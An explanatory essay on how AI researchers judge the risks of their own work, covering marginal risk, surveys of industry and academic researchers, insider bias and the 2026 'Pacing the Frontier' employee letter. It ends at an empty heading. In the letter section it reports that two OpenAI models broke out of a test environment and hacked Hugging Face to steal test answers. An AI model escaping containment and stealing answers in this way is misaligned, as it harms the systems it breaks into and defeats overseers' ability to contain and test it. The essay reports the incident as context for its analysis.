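# How AI researchers assess the risks of their own work

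## What does it mean to assess the risk of one's own work?

AI researchers assess the risks of their own work whenever they decide whether to take a job, publish a method, train a model or release one. Most do this informally, but some write their assessments down, in a questionnaire attached to a paper or in a company's report on the dangers of its products. Legislators, investors and the public rely on these judgements because much of the technology is developed in private and few outsiders can examine it before it goes on sale.

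A few frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general AI models, which can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft contracts. Many people who work at these companies think the technology could end in catastrophe. Whether it makes sense for them to work there anyway depends on which risk they have in mind.

### The field, the employer and the project

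Someone who asks a researcher how dangerous AI is usually wants to know the chance that AI development as a whole causes some great harm. That field-wide risk differs from the risk the researcher's employer creates, and both differ from the risk of the researcher's own project. People frequently shift between these judgements, often within a sentence.

A public exchange in September 2026 shows the difference between assessing the risk of a field, an employer and one's own research. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic because, as Huamani (2026) reported, Coxon thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), agreed about the danger from the field. In a post that appears in Axios' *Anthropic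 insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and added that "Anthropic is trying its best" but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. The two differed over Anthropic, but they were not quite answering the same question about it, since a company can try its best and still make the world more dangerous. Neither gave a figure for how much their own research had raised or lowered the risk.

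Field-wide figures are hard to compare because they can refer to different outcomes. Researchers often call such a figure p(doom). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out. Hubinger's number is for everyone dying within ten years, while Amodei's is for something broader with no date, so the two don't belong on one scale.

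The harms also arise in different ways. Misuse is deliberate harm done with an AI system's help, such as a terrorist using a model to develop a biological weapon. An accident is harm from a model behaving in ways nobody intended, such as giving dangerous medical advice. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Wider social damage comes from the way AI changes jobs, institutions and incentives, even when each system works as designed. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) uses roughly this division, calling the last two "autonomy" and "structural" risks. According to IISD's summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026 uses a coarser division that groups accidents and loss of control as "malfunctions". The finer division is more useful to a researcher judging a project,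 because the same work can reduce one kind of harm while increasing another. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens reduces misuse but does nothing about AI's effects on jobs, and it may add to the wider social damage if it reassures a company enough to release a stronger model.

### Marginal risk

What a researcher needs for a judgement about a job or a project is the difference that the contribution makes:

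marginal risk = P(harm | contribution) − P(harm | no contribution)

The vertical bar means "given". The contribution can be a company, a project or one person's work. A positive result means the contribution makes the harm more likely, and a negative one means it makes the harm less likely.

Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 10%, and that it would be 9.5% without one particular company, which employs 1,000 researchers. The company's marginal risk is half a percentage point. Divided equally among the researchers, that is 0.005 ÷ 1,000, or 5 in a million each. Few people would worry about a risk that small if only their own life were at stake, but here 8 billion people would die, so each researcher's share is 5 in a million times 8 billion, or 40,000 expected deaths. "Expected" is meant in the statistical sense, since the researcher's share almost certainly makes no difference but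 has a tiny chance of determining whether everyone dies.

If the risk without the company would instead be 10.5%, the same calculation gives 40,000 expected lives saved per researcher. Nobody can observe the world without the company, so both the size and the sign of the result depend on a guess about where its staff, customers and money would otherwise have gone.

The equal division is only an illustration, since researchers' effects differ. One researcher may find a technique that brings a dangerous capability forward by a year, while another catches a fault that would have shipped with the product. A third may do work that a new hire would have done just as well, which is the replaceability claim in its simplest form. Much of a person's effect is also indirect. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, think it simplistic to demand that every piece of work reduce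 risk directly, since accidents in complex systems arise from diffuse conditions such as safety culture, competitive pressure and the resources of safety teams. That seems right, but indirect effects can also increase risk. A researcher who never works on a dangerous model can still add to the pressure on colleagues to hurry.

A deeper problem with dividing the total is that marginal risks need not add up to it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that protecting the worker in that mine alone would have changed nothing. Each owner's marginal contribution is therefore zero, even though the five together caused the death. Some courts would hold all five liable. If AI companies resemble the mines, each could have a marginal risk near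 zero while the industry as a whole accounts for the full 10%. If the companies' risks are closer to independent, their marginal risks do add up to the total, or nearly so. Williams and colleagues note that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, two such models could double that chance.

Even so, marginal risk is often more practical to estimate. Williams and colleagues point out that catastrophes are rare and evidence about them is thin, so comparisons can be meaningful even where estimates of absolute probability are little better than guesses. However, the result depends on the baseline. An assessor can get different answers by comparing a model with unaided humans, the AI available at some earlier date, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against using existing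 models as the only baseline, because small increases can then add up to rapid growth in total risk without any single release looking bad.

Marginal risk alone doesn't settle what anyone should do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed a framework for estimating the marginal risk of models that anyone can download. They say it is incomplete as a guide to release decisions because it has no way of weighing the risks against the benefits. A researcher deciding whether to take a job would also need to weigh the two.

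### How a high estimate and a low one fit together

A researcher can, without contradiction, put the field-wide risk at 10% and say that her own work makes the world slightly safer. The 10% is her estimate of the total risk, and the second judgement is about how much her work changes that total. If she builds tools for detecting deception in AI models and thinks the risk would be 10.001% without them, her marginal risk is minus 10 in a million.

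We can infer very little about the risk of her own work from the field-wide estimate, beyond a ceiling on how much risk she can think it adds. If the risk in the world as it stands is 10%, the risk without her work could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Her work could therefore add up to 10 percentage points of risk or remove up to 90.

Paul Christiano, formerly head of alignment at OpenAI, warned in September 2026 that "most people could die" if companies build superintelligence without better alignment. In the same announcement, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Christiano said that the purpose of joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team was to reduce the risks. Christiano evidently expects the marginal risk of working there to be negative. That expectation could be mistaken, but the high field-wide estimate is no evidence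 that it is.

Companies make similar pairs of judgements. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report addressed both the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems and an "absolute" risk. It rated the overall danger from the company's own models between "very low" and "low" across four kinds of catastrophe. In August, Anthropic raised the rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% followed less than four weeks later, but it covers everything that anyone might build in the next ten years. The August rating covers misalignment only in models that already exist, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic defines "absolute" risk as the risk if all developers had models and practices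 like its own, so this also differs from the field-wide risk, because it leaves out any rival who is more careless.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is fairly limited. Readers need both assessments to see how large the danger is and how much the company contributes to it.

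Most surveys of researchers collect only their estimates of the total risk. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) describes a survey of people who publish in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the median respondent put 5% on the worst. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a later survey in which 2,778 researchers answered questions about the field as a whole. Two respondents could both answer 5% even if one thinks her employer has raised the figure by a percentage point and the other thinks his has lowered it by the same amount. To tell them apart, a survey would have to ask what the figure would be if the respondent's employer or project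 had never existed.

### Safety work and capability work

Many researchers would answer that question by pointing to the kind of work they do. Capability work makes models able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Safety work aims to make harm from a model of a given ability less likely or less severe. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide safety work into four areas: robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting hazards such as malicious use or hidden functions), alignment, and systemic safety (addressing dangers in the world around the model).

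Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. A more capable model tends to give more truthful answers, so a researcher can raise its score on a truthfulness test by making it better at everything, including things that help someone build a weapon. *Safetywashing* (2024) argues that developers should claim a safety improvement only where they have made differential progress, meaning more progress on safety than the gain in general capability would bring. The paper also gives reasons why people blur the distinction. Readers tend to assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety, and researchers who want a grant from a safety funder have an incentive to describe their work as safety research.

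Safety researchers therefore face the same question as other AI researchers. Hendrycks and Mazeika created the X-Risk Sheet, a form for researchers to fill in about their own safety papers. The copy in *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering a language model's internal workings, includes a question about how the work might speed up general capabilities or the onset of existential risks. Elsewhere on the sheet, the researchers answer that their method adjusts the behaviour of a fixed model and so does not broadly improve general capabilities. That answer is reasonable for the technique itself. It is harder to judge whether better steering makes models easier to sell and so speeds up development of the next one, and a form that researchers fill in about their own work is a poor way to find out.

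### Those who know most have most at stake

People with no stake in the answer rarely know enough to assess the risk instead. Employees of frontier AI companies see models that nobody outside can use. Anthropic's August report disclosed one, "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5 and meant for internal use only. Employees also know which tests their colleagues rushed and which documented safeguards are mostly not put into practice.

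AI researchers also have careers, friendships and often a great deal of money tied up in the company they work for. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). According to SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026), the company told investors before the sale that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and it presented the share offering as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. Both statements may be sincere and correct, but a company that needs the money has a strong incentive to believe that selling shares will reduce the risks.

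So there are reasons to listen to insiders before anyone else, but also to discount what they say, since a stake in the work can bias their reasoning without their noticing. How much to discount probably depends on which risk they are describing. Self-interest could push estimates of the whole field's risk in either direction. Axios quotes critics who think Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that suits them, whereas an ordinary manufacturer would want to play it down. Self-interest more clearly pushes people to underestimate the risk of their own work, because hardly anyone gains by concluding that their own job makes a catastrophe more likely.

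## Do researchers in industry see less risk than researchers in universities?

Surveys only partly support the idea that researchers at AI companies see less risk than researchers at universities. Company researchers should see less risk if having a stake in the work leads people to underestimate its dangers. In the surveys, they trust AI companies much more than university researchers do and are a little more hopeful about where the technology is heading. The surveys show no clear difference in how seriously the two groups take the chance of a catastrophe, but they are poorly suited to detecting such a difference.

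### Trust in companies

The clearest gap comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 people in the United States who had published or spoken at one of 21 AI conferences. Between August and October 2024, they asked these experts how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Of those working at a college or university, 60% answered "not too much" or "none", compared with 39% of those at private companies.

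University staff made up 66% of the sample and company staff 21%, or about 669 and 213 people. For two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂, in which proportions p₁ and p₂ give some answer, the margin of sampling error on the gap is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

at the usual 95% level. For the question about companies this comes to 7.5 percentage points, so chance alone would hardly ever produce a gap of 21. Most of the other gaps between the sectors are much closer to their margins.

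| Answer | University | Company | Gap (points) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% | 21 | ±7.5 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% | 8 | ±7.7 |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 61% | 50% | 11 | ±7.7 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 45% | 54% | 9 | ±7.7 |
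| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 55% | 63% | 8 | ±7.5 |
| Expect AI to have a negative effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 10% | 7 | ±4.9 |

The eight-point gap between the sectors in the share expecting a positive effect barely exceeds its margin of error. Pew rounds its percentages, so the unrounded gap could be closer to seven points, which would be within the margin. McClain and colleagues describe the two sectors' confidence in government as "similar", though that gap is also eight points. The gap in the share expecting a negative effect is more reliable.

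In percentage points, the two groups disagree far more about companies than about AI's effect on the country, but in relative terms the contrast disappears. University experts were about 1.5 times as likely as company experts to lack confidence in companies, and 1.7 times as likely to expect a negative effect on the country. Few experts in either group expect a negative effect, which leaves less room for a large gap in percentage points on that question. The gap over trust is therefore better established than the gap over outcomes, but it is less clear that it is larger.

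Someone can think that AI will probably do the United States a lot of good and still see a 10% chance of disaster. Pew asked how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" within 20 years, and 20% of the experts said it was extremely or very likely, but the report doesn't break down those answers by employer.

When company experts answer a question about companies, they are partly judging their own employer, and so the risks of their own work. A question about AI's effect on the country is mostly about the field. If self-interest distorts people's judgement of their own work more than their judgement of the field, company and university experts should differ more on the question about companies, and in percentage points they do. However, company staff may also know about precautions that outsiders never see. University researchers are not neutral judges of companies either, since they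 compete with companies for staff and influence over what the field works on.

Even among company experts, a large share (39%) have little or no confidence in their own sector. One told Pew's interviewers that responsibility didn't necessarily play a large role in what companies chose to pursue and how quickly they released it.

Researchers were lukewarm about companies well before chatbots became popular. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2021. Respondents put high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries and Chinese technology companies. Researchers may simply trust organisations made up of people like themselves.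 To check whether academics are any less partial to their own institutions than company staff are, Pew would have needed to ask both groups how much they trusted universities.

It is also unclear how far the Pew result applies to frontier AI companies. The 21 conferences included one on AI in finance and one on language software for healthcare, and "private company" covers banks and start-ups as well as OpenAI. Staff at frontier companies could see more or less risk than the other company experts.

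### Fear of catastrophe

A survey from University College London (UCL) comes closer to comparing how the two sectors see the worst outcomes. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses from the 99,516 researchers with recent AI papers who were invited to take part in June and July 2024. The survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories by hand. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk and another 4.0% about alignment and control, while various kinds of misuse came up far more often. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about the same share of respondents in academia and industry named existential risk.

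This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. Since 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, perhaps 850 of the written answers came from everyone else, including government staff. With groups of that size, the margin of error on the difference between two shares of around 3% is about 1.4 percentage points. If the true shares were 2.5% in one sector and 3.7% in the other, the survey could easily have missed the difference, even though the second share is about 50% higher, roughly the same relative gap that Pew found over trust in companies.

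The question also measures what worries people most, which is a poor guide to how likely they think it is. A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% might still name deepfakes as their main worry because they already exist, while another who puts it at 1% might name extinction because nothing else would be as bad.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than those in other sectors to think the public worries too much about AI's dangers. This is the UCL result that most directly suggests industry sees less risk, although similar shares in every sector thought that most people don't understand the risks.

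Researchers in firms were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%) and slightly more likely to name jobs (9% against 7%). With about 50 categories to compare, two or three differences should pass the usual significance test by chance, and the difference for jobs is small enough to be one of them. About 2% of university researchers named the environment, and almost nobody in firms did. This difference is more suggestive, because companies that train and run large models cause much of the environmental harm directly, through the electricity and water their data centres use. But so few researchers gave this answer that the difference is only weak evidence.

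The best-known estimates of catastrophic risk, which Grace and colleagues collected in October 2023, don't establish whether researchers in industry see less risk than those in universities. The main text of their paper compares respondents by seniority and by where they took their first degree, among other things, but not by employer. The anonymised answers are public, so other researchers can look for further patterns.

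In the same survey, respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If staff at frontier companies think about these risks more than most academics do, that could raise their estimates while self-interest lowered them, and a survey might show no difference between the sectors.

Some interviews suggest that researchers in industry think about the risks more than those in universities. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports a divide between frontier companies and universities over the prospect of AI systems taking over AI research. A participant from a frontier company was impressed that its leaders "are aware of these worries and talk openly about them". Academics described a sceptical culture, and one participant said that anyone who raised such ideas in a university risked "being derided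 for being a bit of a crackpot". A few interviews can't show how common either attitude is, but they do show that someone can take the danger more seriously than most academics do and also have more faith in the people running the company.

### Employer or role?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference. It received 111 responses. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics averaged 3.27, industry researchers and engineers 3.57, and AI safety researchers 1.57.

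Industry respondents were the least worried group, but the percentages and averages that Field reports suggest there were only 14 of them, and only 7 or 8 safety researchers. With so few people, the gap of 0.3 between industry and academia has a margin of error of about 0.7. Industry respondents agreed less than academics did that safety work often slows progress and wastes time (1.86 against 2.29), though that gap could also easily be due to chance.

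The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much too large to be due to chance. Part of it also comes from the sampling, because Field found most of the safety researchers through a Cambridge fellowship programme on AI safety, and people rarely apply for such a fellowship unless they already think the risks are serious.

If role matters this much, a comparison between industry and academia may mislead. A frontier company employs engineers who make models more capable and researchers who try to make them safe, and its average survey response depends on how many of each reply. Two companies could have identical views within each role and still have different averages.

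More recent work has reached very few researchers at frontier AI companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Of the 272 eligible experts, 102 worked at universities and 9 at frontier AI companies. In a group of nine, one person changing their answer shifts the share who gave that answer by about 11 percentage points.

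### Do the questions create the fear?

O'Donovan and colleagues object to how Grace's survey measured risk. Some of its questions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They argue that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain they are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation running the survey focuses on existential risk. Someone who has never thought about extinction still has to give a number, and may feel that zero would be overconfident.

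Grace and colleagues address much of this in the survey's paper. They tried several wordings on random subsets of respondents. Their general question about the long run covered both good and bad outcomes, and they also asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved. The spread of false information worried the most people, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, Grace and colleagues paid participants and gave few clues about the survey's content beforehand. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI.

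The paper also warns against treating experts' predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. It cites a study in which the public's estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked the question.

In the survey, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment by any route, while 51% gave at least a 10% chance that this would result from humans' inability to control AI. Losing control of AI is only one of the routes, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The four-point difference could be chance, but the share should have been lower for the narrower question.

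The critics are right that nobody should rely heavily on the exact figure. But their own question has a different bias, because it asks only for people's greatest worry and so leaves out whatever worries them second most. The answers therefore don't show that 97% of researchers think extinction is unlikely. Misinformation ranks high in both surveys, so they agree more than the dispute suggests.

A leading question distorts a comparison between sectors only if it shifts one sector's answers more than the other's. If it adds three percentage points to everyone's estimate, the gap stays the same. But people at a frontier company may have argued about extinction for years and have a figure ready, while many academics have to come up with one on the spot. In that case the wording would shift the academics' answers more, and could create a gap or close one.

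### Who answers, and who is in each group

These surveys all had low response rates: 15% for Grace's, 12% for Pew's, about 10% for Field's and 7.6% for UCL's. The margins of error given above are accurate only if those who replied resemble those who didn't.

An extreme case shows how much self-selection can matter. The organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience a question adapted from Grace's survey, about the chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40–60% band before the event, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in Grace's survey. The two-year gap between the surveys and some changes to the question probably contributed to the difference, but so did the fact that people who go to an event about existential risk tend to be worried about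 it.

Less obvious self-selection, in who replies to the survey, could account for the whole Pew gap. Suppose 60 of every 100 company experts lack confidence in AI companies, the same share as in universities. If 8% of those 60 reply, along with 18% of the other 40, then 4.8 doubters and 7.2 others reply. The overall response rate is 12%, and only 40% of the company experts who replied lack confidence, which is almost exactly what McClain and colleagues found. Doubters seem unlikely to reply at less than half the rate of others, but a smaller difference is quite plausible, since an employee who distrusts the industry may be wary of telling a pollster so. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of problem in their own survey and found that most groups responded at similar rates.

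The two sectors also employ different mixes of people. In the Pew sample, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, a gap more than three times as large as the one between sectors. If, for example, women made up 25% of the university experts and 10% of the company experts, the difference in gender mix alone would produce a gap of about 4 points (0.15 × 27), half the difference between the sectors.

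Subfield could matter in the same way. Pew's conferences ranged from academic meetings on fairness and accountability, where many speakers study AI's harms, to business events such as the AI Summit New York. Someone who studies biased hiring software has more reason to distrust companies than someone who proves theorems about learning algorithms, even if both work in the same university department. A survey that draws many of its academics from ethics conferences and many of its company staff from trade shows will partly be comparing subfields rather than employers.

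Seniority looks like a weaker explanation. About 40% of Pew's respondents were students, many of them presumably in the university group, so the company experts may well have been more senior. But age made little difference to whether an expert expected a positive effect (57% of those under 30 and 54% of those aged 45 or over). Grace and colleagues also found that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Seniority could still affect trust in companies, but Pew doesn't break those answers down by age.

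### Joining a company or being changed by it

If a better survey removed all these problems and still found a gap in trust, the gap could arise because people who trust AI companies are more willing to work for them (a selection effect) or because working for a company makes people trust it more (an affiliation effect). A survey taken at a single time can't distinguish between these effects.

To see why, let C be the share of company researchers who distrust AI companies and U the share of university researchers who do. Let C* be the share of those same company researchers who would distrust AI companies if they had worked at a university instead. Then

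C − U = (C − C*) + (C* − U)

where C − C* is the affiliation effect and C* − U is the selection effect. Pew's figures are 39% for C and 60% for U, so the total is −21 points. Nobody can observe C*. If it is 60%, the whole gap is an affiliation effect, and if it is 39%, the whole gap is a selection effect. It could even be 30%, in which case working for a company would have made people more distrustful, and the gap would exist only because companies attract such trusting recruits.

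Selection continues after people are hired. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, for example, the industry lost a critic. If enough critics leave, the people who remain will look more trusting as a group, even if none of them has changed their mind.

An affiliation effect could also come from universities. Academics have their own opinions about industry, and a doctoral student may learn distrust from them, just as a new employee may come to trust industry by working at a company. C − C* measures the difference between the two workplaces, so it can't show which of them changed people's views.

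### Following people who change employer

A study could separate the two effects by following the same people over time. Researchers could recruit doctoral students in AI a couple of years before they finish, ask them the same questions every year, and carry on after some have joined companies and others have stayed in universities. A simple estimate would then be

affiliation effect ≈ change among those who join companies − change among those who stay in universities

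The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influences both groups, such as a scandal or an alarming new model. Suppose 45% of future company staff distrust AI companies as students and 35% do two years after joining one. Among those who stay in universities, the share rises from 60% to 62%. The affiliation effect would be −10 − 2 = −12 points. The other 15 points of the final 27-point gap existed before anyone joined a company.

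This assumes that the two groups' views would have changed by the same amount if everyone had stayed at university. Some people probably apply to a company because they already see it more favourably than they used to, and others may start to see it more favourably once they have an offer. Surveying researchers several times before anyone applies would help show whether their views were already changing. A better test would compare people who joined a company with people who accepted an offer from the same company but lost it to a hiring freeze, since both wanted the job.

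People who move from companies back to universities would provide another check. If their trust falls again after the move, the workplace is probably affecting it. If it had already fallen before they resigned, they probably left because they had changed their minds.

Such a study would need a few hundred people who change employer to detect a shift of ten points, and they would have to be persuaded to keep answering after signing confidentiality agreements. It should also include separate questions about trust in the person's own employer, trust in AI companies generally, the field-wide risk, and what that risk would be if the employer had never existed, because a new employee might come to trust the company without lowering her estimate of the field-wide risk.

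Even a large affiliation effect wouldn't prove that company researchers are biased, because they may have learned something reassuring. A study could test this by asking company and university researchers for predictions that can be checked later, such as whether a company will publish a promised safety report on time or delay a release after a failed test. If people become more trusting after joining a company and their predictions improve, they have probably learned something, but if their predictions get worse, the job has probably distorted their judgement.

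## What do employees of the leading AI companies say about the risk?

Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of staff at frontier AI companies about how dangerous they think AI is. General surveys of AI researchers reach too few of them, and a proper sample would probably need the companies' help, since only they know exactly who works there. The best available evidence is a small survey from 2021, an open letter that more than a thousand employees signed in July 2026, and public statements by a few individuals. All of these people chose to speak, so this evidence doesn't show how common any view is.

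The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that wants better protection for AI company employees, surveys staff at frontier companies, mostly about how they would report a problem. It developed its questions with Coventry University and uses the answers for its own strategy and research, not to compare companies. *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast page from The Cognitive Revolution, describes an earlier survey in which roughly half of the respondents were not confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern.

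### A small survey from 2021

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. They included staff at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centres and a grant-maker, as well as people who had recently left OpenAI. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports 44 replies.

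For the second question, respondents estimated the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% overall, 70% among MIRI staff and 26% among those who gave OpenAI as their affiliation. One respondent put the chance at 2% and another at 96%.

The MIRI and OpenAI groups are too small to show much about either organisation. Only 27 people gave an affiliation. Five worked at MIRI and the other 22 at OpenAI and three other organisations. Nobody marked DeepMind. The five MIRI respondents averaged 80%, which raised the mean of the whole survey from about 35% to 40%. People rarely join MIRI unless they already think the danger is large, so much of the gap with OpenAI is probably a selection effect.

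The question also covers much more than extinction. One respondent pointed out that it could include a future far better than the present but not as good as it could have been. Bensinger surveyed specialists in AI risk, so the 26% does not measure the views of the engineers who made up much of OpenAI's staff.

In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the two university centres would assign a probability above 10% to a statement close to the survey's first question. In the survey, only 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers from those organisations (58%) answered that question with a probability above 10%. Views may have shifted in the four years between, but Bensinger, who knew the field well, seems to have overestimated how worried other people in it were. This is a reason for caution when insiders describe what their colleagues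 believe.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

The signatories warned of "a real risk" that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control AI once AI systems could do much of the research themselves. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that there would be a way to slow everyone down later if necessary. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down now.

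*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a list saved by a GitHub user, has 1,134 signatories from the first day, 267 of whom withheld their names. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Andrew Trask calculated the share of each company that signed by dividing that evening's slightly higher counts by the number of employees on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduced the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026).

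| Company | First-day signatories | Share of all signatories | Share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | no estimate |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google's. These rates are rough because the LinkedIn headcounts include recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers. Google's rate also appears to be based on signatories from all of Google but the headcount of Google DeepMind alone, which would make it too high.

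Of the 70 signatories who left public comments, about 20 blamed competition between companies or countries. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that competition seemed to keep every company's work on catastrophic risks to a minimum, even though most industry leaders thought the chance of disaster "uncomfortably high".

Others described how fast their jobs were changing. Nicholas Joseph, who leads Anthropic's work on pretraining (the stage at which a model learns from a vast amount of data), wrote that the models did more of his team's work every month and that nobody could be sure where this would level off. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams had to rush every few months to prevent new risks and would eventually face a problem that needed more time.

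A third group mainly wanted a plan in place before an emergency. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, called deliberate pacing "potentially extreme" and thought it might never be needed, but argued that governments couldn't safely invent it during a crisis. Some were clearly reluctant to sign. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI was "deeply wary" of what any government might do with such powerful technology.

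### What a signature shows

The employees who signed this letter assessed the risk differently. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic thought the current pace of development was not yet dangerous. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at the same company, called the attempt to build machines smarter than humans "insane and suicidal". Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. An anonymous signatory from Google wanted more time for research "even if the risk is very low".

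Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks it was deliberately worded so that people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the opening, which describes a better future as "not guaranteed", glosses over a dispute about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%.

The signatories may not agree on what they want. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". But Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who signed, later wrote that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the letter's intent.

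It is equally hard to learn anything from the 90% of Anthropic staff who did not sign on the first day. If only very worried people sign, a 10% signing rate could mean that half of the staff are very worried and a fifth of those signed, or that 90% are very worried and a ninth of those signed. People who did not sign may have thought the risk was small, but they may also have been on holiday, distrusted the government or, like Soares, found the letter too weak.

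The differences in signing rates between companies could reflect how welcome the letter was at each as much as how worried employees were. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee who signs something the boss has also signed takes little risk and may even benefit. The signing rate was highest at Anthropic, where the chief executive and several co-founders signed, and lowest at Google, for which Mowshowitz mentions no endorsement. It isn't clear, though, how many people knew of their employer's support when they signed.

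If the companies had opposed the letter, a thousand signatures would have been much stronger evidence of alarm. 267 people signed anonymously, which suggests that some saw a risk in signing even though the companies didn't oppose it, but they may have feared attention from strangers more than trouble at work.

### The exchange of September 2026

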